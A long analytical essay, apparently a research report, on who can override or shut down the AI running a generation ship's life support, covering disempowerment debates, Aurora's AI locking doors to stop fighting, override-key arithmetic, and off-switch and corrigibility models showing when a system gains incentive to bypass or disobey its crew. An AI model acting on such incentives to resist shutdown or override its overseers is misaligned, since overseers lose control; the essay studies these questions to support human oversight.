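Fear of a fatal error is a stronger substitute for competition as a reason to defer to the ship's system. A crew that ruins its air or water cannot call for help, and nobody has much experience of running a sealed habitat. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025), a website's review of a starship design, reports that Soviet experiments kept people in a fully closed system for up to 180 days, and that a Chinese project apparently managed about a year. The American project Biosphere 2 had serious trouble with carbon dioxide and food. A computer-modelling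 study, *Interstellar systems at the edge of chaos*, found sets of conditions that can make an otherwise stable life-support system collapse. A council member who knew all this could reasonably hesitate to overrule software with a good record.

She might also expect more blame if people died after she changed the rations than if they died after she followed the system's advice. Even a council with no rivals could therefore gradually come to approve everything.

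Fear is a less reliable pressure than competition, though. A firm can lose customers to an automated rival whatever its managers believe about AI, but fear leads to delegation only while people think the system is less likely than they are to make a fatal error. One serious mistake by the system could change their minds within a day. Designers can also reduce the fear without delegating anything. The modelling study suggests larger buffers, more redundancy and greater adaptability. With 60 tonnes a day missing, a reserve of 60 tonnes gives people one day to decide, and a reserve of 600 tonnes gives them ten. The imaginary council, which gave up its veto because 120 tonnes were lost while it waited, could have built a bigger tank instead.

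A lone ship is also at a disadvantage because it has no neighbours to compare itself with. On Earth, if one country automates its water rationing and a neighbour keeps human officials, people in both can compare the results. A crew with a single water system can find out how well people would ration water only by letting them try.

### The case that people would fight back

A crew might also refuse to hand decisions to the ship's system. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that stories of gradual disempowerment are unlikely to unfold as described. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, job losses and other harms from AI build up until society collapses.

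Jedlička's main complaint is that both accounts contain many feedback loops in which one loss of human influence leads to another, but none that slow the process down. People in these scenarios barely react to what is happening to them. He traces this to *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. He also objects to treating society as a set of interacting systems, because this tends to leave out conflict and the choices of individuals and groups. The scenarios extend current trends while assuming that people's attitudes will stay the same.

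Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through. The internet and the nuclear bomb give this view some support, since both depended on governments that wanted them and paid for the research. Jedlička uses such cases only as illustrations and does not claim that AI will follow any one of them.

Beliefs can matter as much as facts in these reactions. In the sociologist Robert Merton's example, customers who wrongly think a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and make it fail. On the imaginary ship, a rumour that the system favours the upper decks could lead people to open valves by hand and force the council to suspend automatic rationing, even if the rations were fair.

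Jedlička lists several other processes that could redirect the path:

- Supporters and opponents of AI organise against each other.
- Early choices become expensive to reverse.
- Countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different political systems.
- People grow attached to AI systems, or push back because they feel pressured.

He concludes that the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly, and he calls an abrupt change a *social singularity*. People's expectation of very powerful AI would cause it, possibly before any such AI existed. The equivalent on a ship would be a revolt over the plan to abolish the veto, years before the council voted on it.

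Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They expect some opposition, but they expect it to fail because the pressures reinforce one another across society. People who try to use the state to protect their economic power, for example, find that firms are using economic power to influence the state. Jedlička can fairly respond that this does not show why the opposition would fail.

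On a ship the criticism is even stronger, because there are no rich firms to lobby the council and 1,500 people can organise quickly. But some of the processes Jedlička himself describes would help the system. A crew that had removed its manual valves to save weight would find automatic rationing very hard to reverse, and people who had talked to the same AI since childhood might side with it. His critique is a reason to think dependence is less likely to grow smoothly, but it doesn't make any particular outcome more likely. Neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how strong the opposing forces would be.

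### A takeover that readers might approve

A ship's system can also gain power suddenly when the crew is in conflict. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015), a generation ship carrying about two thousand people reaches the star Tau Ceti. The attempt to settle a moon there fails when the settlers fall ill and die. The survivors disagree bitterly over whether to stay at Tau Ceti or return to Earth, and people begin killing one another. The ship's AI closes the doors between parts of the ship and stops the fighting. The crew then splits, with one group staying and the other setting out for Earth.

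Many readers will think the AI was right to overrule the crew, and if a ship's system is ever justified in doing that, it seems justified here. People were dying, and no human authority could stop the deaths. The AI belonged to neither side and didn't impose its own choice of destination.

But the AI narrates most of the book, so readers can follow its reasoning and see that it means well. A crew member behind a locked door would have to guess its motives from its behaviour, and a system protecting her would look much like one taking control for its own ends. A good outcome in a novel also can't show how often such interventions would go well.

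The AI could end the fighting only because it already controlled the doors. On a real ship, a crew would have good reasons to give it that control, since closing a door within seconds can contain a fire or a leak. They could approve this safety feature without considering whether the system should use it on people. Similarly, a system that sets every household's water ration to prevent shortages can also cut off a household that disobeys. Each task the crew delegates gives the system a power it could use for other purposes, and in a crisis several of these powers together can quickly become something like a government.

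### What starship designers have proposed

In July 2025 the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a British non-profit, announced the winners of a contest to design the habitat and society of a generation ship. Project Hyperion, which ran the contest, asked for a home for 500 to 1,500 people on a voyage of 250 years. Teams had to describe the society's power relations and its economic and political structure. They could choose to keep essential knowledge in software, robots, libraries or people. The requirements and judging criteria in the public brief did not cover who could overrule an AI, though registered teams also received separate guidelines on society.

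Chrysalis, the winning design in the Project Hyperion competition, is a cylinder 58 kilometres long that would take about 400 years to reach the planet Proxima Centauri b. Live Science's *Proposed spacecraft could carry up to 2,400 people on a one-way trip* gives the planned population as about 1,500, but Universe Today's *The Winners of the Project Hyperion Generation Ship Competition have been Announced!* gives it as about 600. In Project Hyperion's *Design Competition Results 2025*, the team describes a ship on which humans, robots and AI agents share information, experiences and decision-making. According to the team's pitch, which Live Science quotes, the people who govern the ship would collaborate with AI. The team expects this collaboration to make the society more resilient, help knowledge pass between generations and give a deeper view of how the whole ship works. Robots could run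 the outermost level, a warehouse.

"Sharing" and "collaborating" would describe any of the four ways of rationing water. A council that reads the system's advice and rejects it is collaborating with AI, and so is one that receives a report after the system has reduced the water flow. The statement does not specify which decisions the AI shares, whether it may act before anyone approves, who can veto it, or who can change these rules.

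On the generation ship described in Supercar Blondie's *This 'generational ship' has been designed to take humans*, everyone aboard would meet once a year to decide on policies, resource use and the ship's direction. If the filters failed a month after a meeting, the governors and the AI could set rations for eleven months before everyone met again.

The plan for choosing the crew could also affect how closely people watched the AI. Three or four generations would live in sealed habitats in Antarctica before launch, while the project selected and monitored the traits an interstellar population should have and built a strong group identity. Centauri Dreams describes this as almost totalitarian. Cooperation would help a small society survive, but people whose families had spent 70 or 80 years in a programme that prized it might be slow to complain about their rations, which could weaken the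 opposition that Jedlička expects.

The other entries range from relying heavily on AI to deliberately using simple technology. The table combines the teams' and jury's comments with details from Universe Today and from Davies (2025), in *Project Hyperion Competition Results*.

| Entry | Result | Control and government |
|---|---|---|
| WFP Extreme | Second | Inhabitants have the freedom to solve problems and shape their own lives |
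| Systema Stellare Proximum | Third | AI navigation; robots constantly repair the shield |
| The Belgian Space Hikers | Honourable mention | "Layered AI governance" |
| EBS: Endless Beyond the Stars | Honourable mention | Government by negotiation |
| Orion | Honourable mention | Low-tech design that emphasises passing on knowledge |
| Principium Hereditatis | Honourable mention | Adults take part in decisions through an advisory forum; leaders act quickly in emergencies |

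The jury praised the Belgian team's AI governance without explaining what its layers were or which of them made the final decisions. Navigation by AI may raise fewer problems than rationing by AI if people have already chosen the destination, because steering towards it, unlike choosing a new one, is mostly a technical matter.

In *Principium Hereditatis*, a Project Hyperion entry, a fictional resident recalls how contaminated water made a quarter of the population ill. The engineers had upgraded the system bit by bit, and microbes had spread from a remnant of the original equipment. Finding the cause took a week, partly because nobody expected such a simple fault in such an advanced system. Meanwhile, people handled the rationing badly. Those with their own filters sold clean water to their neighbours, and the senior officials among them went unpunished.

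The story is fictional and was written to present a design, but it shows why a crew might want to take rationing away from people. Residents who had lived through that week would have good reason to vote for a system that divided the water by a fixed rule, but they might not think to ask who could change the rule later.

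## Who may grant or withdraw the system's authority

Before launch, founders on Earth would decide who may change a generation ship's rules. They would choose the ship's AI system, set its limits and name the people who could override it. Everyone born aboard would live under those choices without having agreed to them. If a choice turned out badly, Earth could not correct it in time or make anyone aboard accept a correction.

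### How quickly Earth loses its say

Suppose the ship cruises at 1% of the speed of light and Earth answers every message at once. Ignoring the time spent accelerating, the crew's wait for an answer is

wait = 2*v* ÷ (1 − *v*) × time since launch

where *v* is the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 1%, the wait is about 2% of the time since launch. The last column of the table gives my examples of decisions that could wait that long.

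| Time since launch | Wait for an answer | A decision that could wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 days | Next month's water rations |
| 10 years | 74 days | Next year's crops |
| 50 years | 1 year | A reactor overhaul planned well ahead |
| 400 years | 8 years | Almost none |

Earth would lose the ability to enforce its decisions before it lost the ability to give advice. A second ship launched 50 years after the first, at twice the speed, would need another 50 years to catch up.

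### What space law covers

The main law on spacecraft is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The state must authorise the companies' activities and keep them under "continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and its personnel while they are in space.

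Authorisation would work for a starship because it happens before launch. A government could refuse permission until it had examined the ship's system and the rules for overriding it. Supervision would be useful for a few years, after which officials would mostly be reading about events they could no longer change. The treaty sets no time limit on jurisdiction, so a court on Earth could in principle try someone for a crime committed in year 300 of the voyage, although only the people aboard could carry out the sentence.

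The treaty is poorly suited to people born on a ship. Its drafters did not define "personnel", and it is unclear whether the word covers a child who has never joined a crew. Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage to other states and their people, so passengers who are nationals of that state would have no claim under it. Only states can propose amendments or withdraw, so the people aboard could do neither unless their ship became a state.

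Everyone NASA provides for the International Space Station must obey the orders of the station's commander under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2023). NASA may also require astronauts who work for the government to sign an agreement on their conduct. The crew's code of conduct, reprinted in the same regulations, establishes a chain of command in orbit and the relationship between managers in orbit and on the ground. The commander enforces safety procedures on behalf of all the station's partners.

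That arrangement could work on a trip to Mars, because the agencies would still have picked the commander and the crew would have accepted the rules before leaving. In an emergency, her orders might stand for 45 minutes before anyone on Earth could object, which is awkward but tolerable. On a generation ship, the arrangement would become harder to maintain when she had to be replaced, because the agencies would be choosing among people they had never met, and the people taking orders would never have agreed to the rules.

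### Rules for ships without crews

Shipping regulators have been more specific about what the person in charge of an automated vessel must be able to do. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for cargo ships that software or people ashore can operate. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

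Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), every ship it covers should have a human master who is responsible for its safety at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work in a control centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Only one person should be master at any moment, and a new master needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking command. Navigation software should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the software it controls.

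On a starship, these rules would require the captain to be aboard, however good the radio link is. They would also rule out a red handle that works only if the ship's system is running properly.

A person can be named master of a ship and still lack the information, time or authority to command it. Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. The officer whose handle worked but whose display hid the failing scrubber had a similar problem. Neves da Luz suggests that regulators study near misses and failed attempts to intervene, since a long run of uneventful voyages may reveal little about whether a master could take over. He also notes that the code leaves legal liability unsettled.

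The maritime code relies on outside inspectors. A ship's certificate lapses if the ship misses a required survey, and major changes to its software require another survey. A starship could adopt the same rule, but its inspectors would have to be people who live aboard. In a population of 1,500, they would probably know the people whose work they were inspecting, and might depend on them for air.

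### The European Union's rule on oversight

The EU's AI Act applies the same principle to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

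These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

Article 14 mostly covers what an overseer can do. It leaves open who should appoint the overseer, because on Earth that is usually obvious. A hospital that buys an AI system assigns its own staff to watch it, and a court can punish the hospital if it doesn't. On a generation ship, the builders would be dead, and the organisation using the system might be the council the system advises. The people aboard would need to decide who can appoint and dismiss the overseers.

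### Can anyone consent for the unborn?

The founders could obtain consent from the first crew but not from their descendants. In *Generation Ships and their Consequences* (2025), a conversation published by Centauri Dreams, Alex Tolley suggests a partial solution. A large space habitat might orbit the Sun for generations before its residents voted to leave for another star. He thinks the ethical problem would presumably disappear if anyone who preferred to stay behind could do so.

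This is much better than confining volunteers' grandchildren to a ship they have never seen, and the residents would already know how their habitat worked. But the vote excludes children too young to take part on the day of departure, as well as everyone born later.

Defenders of the voyage can reply that nobody chooses where to be born. Children on Earth grow up under constitutions, debts and borders that they never agreed to, and most people don't think their parents wronged them by having them. Tolley compares a comfortable ship to life on a small island in the early industrial period, though he acknowledges that adventurous islanders could leave.

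The descendants would also owe their existence to the voyage. If the founders had stayed at home, they would have had different children, or none. If life aboard is worth living, it is therefore hard to say that the voyage made any particular descendant worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. As a defence of the founders, this reasoning is too broad. It would also excuse founders who had arranged for every child to be a servant, since those children would not otherwise have existed either.

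The servants would have a complaint because the founders could have sent the same ship with fairer rules. This suggests separating the limits that come with any starship from those that somebody chose. People born in deep space cannot vote to step outside or go home, but the founders could easily let later generations decide whether software sets the water rations. The less able people are to leave, the stronger their claim to a say in how others run the ship. The founders would still need a way to keep the ship safe while its rules changed, which this moral argument does not provide.

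### Cockell on air and tyranny

In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that the lethal surroundings of space will require more safety regulation than anywhere on Earth, even the polar regions. He expects people there to depend on one another so heavily that some will gain powerful means of controlling the rest, while many of the usual barriers to tyranny will be weak or absent. He adds that the laws needed to protect freedom could grow so extensive that they became a kind of despotism.

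Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021), summarizing Cockell's ideas, explains that a shortage of oxygen in space becomes a political danger when somebody can withhold the supply. If one control room supplies air to every deck of a ship, whoever runs it can threaten the residents of any deck without sending guards there. The residents can't wait out the dispute, and if they strike, they may run out of air before the strike leaves the control room without workers.

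Part of Cockell's remedy is what he calls freedom engineering, which means designing a settlement so that no one can easily monopolise what people need to live. In *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, he calls for many institutions that encourage competition, and singles out oxygen production as the clearest case. A ship might give each of five districts its own air plant and technicians, with connecting ducts that a neighbour could open if one plant failed. This would require extra mass, space and labour, but it would let a district refuse a bad order without losing its air supply.

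Nobody has lived under a government in space, so Cockell relies on comparison. On the blog The Page 99 Test (2022), he describes drawing on communities from Israeli kibbutzim to Scottish islands, and sees a tendency in highly interdependent places for conformity and regulation to grow until the society becomes tyrannical. People could leave these places more easily than they could leave a settlement surrounded by vacuum. The comparison may therefore understate the danger, but it also can't show how often a sealed settlement would become tyrannical.

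In Space Settlement Progress' interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell acknowledged that a tyrannical settlement's bad reputation might eventually make recruitment difficult and so discourage tyranny. He still advised designers to assume that people will try to create a tyranny, because a population already living under one may be hard to free. On a generation ship, even the need to recruit would not discourage tyranny, because future citizens would be born aboard.

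### Does it help if a machine controls the air?

A machine could remove some of the temptations that worry Cockell. Software that supplies every deck by a fixed rule has no family or financial interest in who gets clean water. Automatic rationing would have given the officials in *Principium Hereditatis* less opportunity to sell water from their own filters. It would also be useless to bribe or threaten officials into closing a valve if none of them could close it.

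But human valve keepers can also refuse. A dictator who orders twenty technicians to cut off a deck has to worry that some of them have friends there, or fear what will happen to them if he loses. If the order goes to software, he may need only one person with permission to change its rules. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about whole societies, where rulers' dependence on people's work has limited what they can do to those people.

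Automation makes petty abuse harder and a complete takeover easier. I expect it to worsen the danger on a ship where one account controls every air plant, because seizing control of the air supply is far more serious than a technician's favouritism. It could lessen the danger if the rule for supplying air were public, each district had its own plant, and changing the rule required people from several districts to act. Nobody has measured either effect in a sealed settlement.

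Separate plants offer less protection if they all run the same software. Even if five districts each have their own plant, a person who can update all five copies at once has a monopoly. The system itself could also have a monopoly if it could change its own rules. Cockell's argument applies to any single controller of the air, and people could be unable to escape that controller's mistakes even if it did not want power.

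### A commander, a council or everyone

Somebody aboard must be able to withdraw the system's authority, and there are three obvious candidates.

**A commander** could act within seconds. If the system started venting air, a single officer on duty could override it without gathering a quorum. The maritime rule of one master at a time also prevents two people from giving conflicting orders. But one person can be drunk, mistaken or ambitious. The commander could also be too loyal to the software, or choose officers who would never question her. If Earth could not appoint a replacement and the ship had no other check on her, the crew would have to remove her by force or wait for her to retire.

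**An elected council** guards against one person's bad judgement. Voters can dismiss its members, and a recorded debate gives people some idea of why they acted. It is slow, and influenza kept the imaginary council from meeting for three days. A faction can also control a council with minority support. Suppose 900 voters live in nine districts of 100, each electing one member. A faction that wins 51 votes in each of five districts controls the council with 255 votes, or 28% of the total. It could then take control of rationing from the system and give that control to its friends without breaking any rules.

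**The whole population** is much harder to capture. A vote of everyone gives people who live under the system a direct say, which matters if they never agreed to it. But most voters could not judge a fault in the air plant, and a rumour might persuade them to switch off a system that was working. A majority might also use the vote against a minority. If two-thirds of the people live on the upper decks, a fair count could still leave the lower decks short of water.

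No single person or group can safely hold this power for every decision, so it could be divided according to how quickly each decision must be made. The commander could suspend the system's control of a function immediately, but the suspension would end unless the council confirmed it within perhaps three days. The council could move a function up or down the automation scale for ordinary reasons. Changing who holds these powers would require a vote of everyone aboard. This arrangement would let the commander respond to an emergency, such as a loss of cabin air, without waiting for a vote, but would prevent the commander from keeping control for long without the council's support.

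### If a faction seizes the override

Requiring several people to act together makes the override harder to misuse, but also harder to use in an emergency. Suppose five officers each have a key, and they can take control of the air from the system only when enough of them turn their keys. Suppose also that each officer has a 5% chance of joining a wrongful takeover and, in a real emergency, an 80% chance of being available and willing to act.

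| Keys needed | Enough officers join a takeover | Too few respond to an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.0001% | 67% |

With these invented numbers, two keys look like a good compromise for the air supply, where failing to respond could kill people. Three might suit a function such as workshop water, where a delay would do less harm. The EU has a similar rule for some uses of remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission, at least two competent people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

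The calculation assumes that the officers decide independently, but members of a faction do not. If three of the five come from one powerful family, a rule requiring three keys gives no protection against that family. Choosing officers from different districts and having different groups appoint them would help.

An override that gives its holder control of every valve is worth fighting over. If it instead returned each air plant to its own district's technicians, a faction that seized it would still need the technicians' cooperation.

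In the maritime code, IMO recommends a separate mechanism to isolate a control centre ashore if an intruder compromises it. The ship then enters a predefined safe condition, or someone takes control from another place, possibly on board. The centre gets its link back only after people have checked that it is secure.

A starship could have a second control room for the same purpose, but somebody would have to declare the first one compromised. If only the people inside the first room could do that, a faction that seized it would keep quiet. If the ship's system could do it, the system might mistake an unusual order for an attack and lock out legitimate overseers. Giving the decision to officers elsewhere on the ship avoids both problems but creates another group that a faction might try to win over.

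### How far the founders should bind their descendants

Suppose the founders require the ship to keep thirty days of reserve oxygen and forbid later generations to change the rule. That restriction on people in year 100 may be the only way to protect those alive in year 200. A council facing a hard year might gamble on running the reserve down, particularly if nobody aboard had lived through a shortage. Later generations might also abolish the rule because they no longer knew which accident it was meant to prevent. Either decision could leave the next generation without a ship.

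Suppose that in year 210 the reserve tank begins to corrode, which the founders did not foresee, and engineers have to empty it for repairs. If the founders' rule exists only on paper, the engineers can break it and explain themselves afterwards. If the founders built it into the ship's system, the valves may not open, and a rule made by people long dead would block engineers who are trying to save their own lives.

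Founders can be wrong about machines they have built but never run for a century. The IMO plans to test its voluntary code in practice before making one binding, and states can amend the Outer Space Treaty or leave it on a year's notice. A starship's founders could not run a four-hundred-year trial before launch, and their descendants could not leave. Both are reasons to let the people aboard amend more of their rules than people on Earth might need to.

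Full freedom to amend is also risky, because one generation could use it to end the freedom of later ones. A council could vote to give the ship's system permanent control of its own rules, or to melt down the manual valves for scrap. It could replace a bad ration order the next month, but it might be unable to reverse either of these votes.

This gives the founders a reason to make some rules harder to change than others. They could protect a safety limit such as the oxygen reserve by requiring, for example, two votes a year apart to change it, with an emergency exception that needs several keys. They could ban outright only changes that would stop later generations from amending the rules. Even that ban would bind people who never agreed to it, but its purpose would be to preserve their children's ability to amend the rules.

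The ban would still need an enforcer. If the system enforced it, it would have to decide which votes threatened later generations, and could block a legitimate reform by classing it as a threat. I would leave that judgement to people, perhaps a court whose members the districts appoint separately. A determined majority could ignore the court, and the founders could not stop it. They would be accepting that risk to avoid giving software a permanent veto over the people aboard.

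## Whether people could still stop or correct the system

A council may have the right to withdraw the system's authority but be unable to do so, because the same software keeps the air breathable. A crew that shut down its ship's system would almost immediately need another way to run the air, power and cooling, whereas an engineer on Earth can shut down a faulty program and investigate it the next morning.

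### How long a crew could manage with the system off

Carbon dioxide gives a rough idea of the time available. A person breathes out about a kilogram of it a day, which takes up about 0.55 cubic metres. If nothing removes the gas, its share of the air rises by two percentage points, enough to give many people headaches, in

days = 0.02 × cabin volume per person in cubic metres ÷ 0.55

A Mars crew with 25 cubic metres per person would have about 22 hours, and people on a generation ship with 1,000 cubic metres each would have about five weeks. This simple calculation assumes well-mixed air and no plants. A reactor without cooling might allow only minutes.

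Stopping the system safely therefore requires a fallback that works without it. A web page on starship design, *maintenance and repair*, describes two options, redundant systems or a ship that can survive a shutdown and restart. For the imaginary scrubber, the fallback could be a clockwork timer that switches beds every four hours. The timer would waste power and wear out the beds sooner, but anyone with a watch could check it.

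The crew would rarely need to shut down the whole system. They could take away only its control of the scrubber, or go back to last year's version of the software. But a partial stop works only if the parts are really separate. Disconnecting the system from the scrubber's valve achieves little if the system still controls the power to the scrubber's fans.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a proposal for AI goals that accept changes, describes three requirements that Carey and Everitt set out in 2023. An AI should shut down when people ask, keep them informed enough to know when to ask, and cause no harm by shutting down. On a ship, whether a shutdown is harmless depends at least as much on hardware, such as pipes and timers, as on software.

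### The off-switch game

Even with a good fallback, the software might stop people from switching to it. A program whose goal is clean air can't clean the air once it is off, so staying on helps it reach that goal, even if it has no fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical game to work out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

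The game has one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount *U* to the person, which may be positive or negative. The person knows whether the action is good for her, while the robot has only an estimate. The robot's aim is to do whatever is best for her. It moves first and has three options:

- Act at once without asking, which yields *U*.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
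- Switch itself off, which also yields 0.

If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other options, because she allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either, since her choice then gives it information it lacked. The robot gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain of *U*, or if it treats the off switch as a random event that carries no information about what the person wants.

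The result assumes a robot that already aims at the person's good. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that building such a robot is a difficult open problem.

### A crew that makes mistakes

Suppose the ship's system could flush a cooling loop. It estimates a 90% chance that the flush will help the crew, worth +10, and a 10% chance that it will do damage, worth −20. Acting alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. A crew that always judged correctly would allow every good flush and block every bad one, so deferring to it would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

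Now suppose the crew gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the flush is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. The limit depends heavily on how sure the system is.

| System's estimate that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring is better if the crew errs less than |
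|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

A system that defers only because deferring is useful has less reason to do so as the crew loses skill. Suppose the crew's error rate rises over thirty years from 6% to 12% and then to 25%, as the water council's did. The value of deferring falls from 8.3 to 7.7 and then to 6.2, so by the third decade the system does better by acting alone. A long run of successes could have the same effect even if the crew kept its skill. If that record raised the system's confidence from 90% to 99%, even the original crew's 6% error rate would be too high for deferring to be worthwhile.

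The system does better by acting alone if the crew wrongly blocks more than 22% of good flushes, even if the crew never lets a bad one through. When the crew approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 7, the same as acting alone, so the system gains nothing by bypassing the crew and might obey perfectly for decades after they have stopped checking. The system would therefore have the strongest incentive to bypass a crew that still intervenes but does it badly.

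Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a more forgiving case, in which the person errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = *σ*² × E(*π*′) − |*μ*| × P(*C*)

Here E(*π*′) measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value to her rises, and P(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain and she has good judgement. The paper's example of the opposite is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and he has little idea when to press the button.

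Designers could make the system less certain, but that would make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the required balance as delicate, because a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, and a ship's system would have thousands.

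The lack of a fallback can also remove the system's reason to defer to the crew. In the original game, switching the robot off is worth 0. Suppose that on a ship with no clockwork timers it is worth −50, and that the crew can refuse an action only by switching the system off. Even a crew that knew the flush would do damage would allow it, because −20 is better than −50. The crew would therefore always say yes, and the system would learn nothing by asking.

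### Obeying people who give poor orders

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person really wants and acts on that estimate. If the person's orders are sometimes poor, the best estimating robot does better on average than the obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying.

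In their simulations, the estimating robot followed fewer orders as it learned, until it obeyed only those that were best for the person. When the orders were poor, the robot learned more slowly but had more to gain by ignoring them. A crew that is losing its skills would be in the same situation as in the flushing example, but over many decisions.

The robot could lose this advantage if its model of what people care about left something out. It then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Including irrelevant items in the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. When the council members drew on the water reserve to keep the hospital laundry open, a system whose model covered thirst and harvests but not clean bedding would have treated their order as an error and learned to discount their judgement. The founders of a generation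 ship would have to guess what people in year 250 will care about, so omissions seem very likely.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect this problem. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its own method would have led it to obey each order if it had seen only that one. With a suitable model, it should nearly always have obeyed. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. On a long voyage, one trial at launch would not be enough, because each generation may care about something new.

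### When the system has information the crew lacks

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the available code suits the old system or the new one, and she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

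| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person should refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one. Together they then average +1. That average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The best plan for both of them therefore includes bypassing the person, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goals are hers.

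An assistant loses nothing by deferring to a person who knows everything it knows. A ship's crew could not absorb the readings of every sensor aboard, and giving the crew somewhat more information might not make the assistant defer more often. In another version of the example, the person sees only the first digit of her system's version number, and the assistant always asks her. Once she sees the whole number, the assistant asks less often under the best plan. Garber and colleagues found that letting the assistant send more messages can also make it ask less often.

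These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The model also covers only one decision and assumes that asking has no drawbacks. Even so, following the advice to give the officer a better display of the scrubber beds might not make a system of this kind ask her more often, though the display would still help her judge its proposals.

Some of the difficulty disappears if people and the system can tell each other what they know. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a person has no incentive to lie to a robot whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences. But a ship has many people with competing preferences, so a district short of water might well exaggerate its needs.

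### Accepting correction without a calculation

In all these models, the system calculates whether to defer. Another view is that it should accept correction even when it calculates that the correction is a mistake, because the calculation may be wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist.

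The flushing example shows why this could be worth having. With a crew that errs 25% of the time, deferring is worth 6.25 and acting alone is worth 7, so deferring appears worse by 0.75. But suppose the system has underestimated the chance of damage, which is really 30%. Acting alone is then worth only 1, while deferring to the same crew is worth 3.75. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the error, because the system would use the same wrong estimate. A crew might therefore accept a small loss on most decisions to protect against the system being overconfident.

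*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out four requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible system. The table applies them to the red handle that disconnects the ship's system from the scrubber.

| Demand | At the scrubber |
|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off | The system does not work around the handle after someone pulls it. |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the people responsible | The gauges show the officer the true readings. |
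| Tend to repair safety measures that break | The system has a robot free the handle if it rusts. |
| Preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes | Next year's version of the software still obeys the handle. |

There is no accepted method for building a system that will let people stop or correct it. Soares and colleagues examined mathematical goals meant to make an agent shut down on command without trying to prevent or cause the command. None met all their requirements, and they left the problem "wide-open". According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to sabotage the switch or to repair it if it gets stuck.

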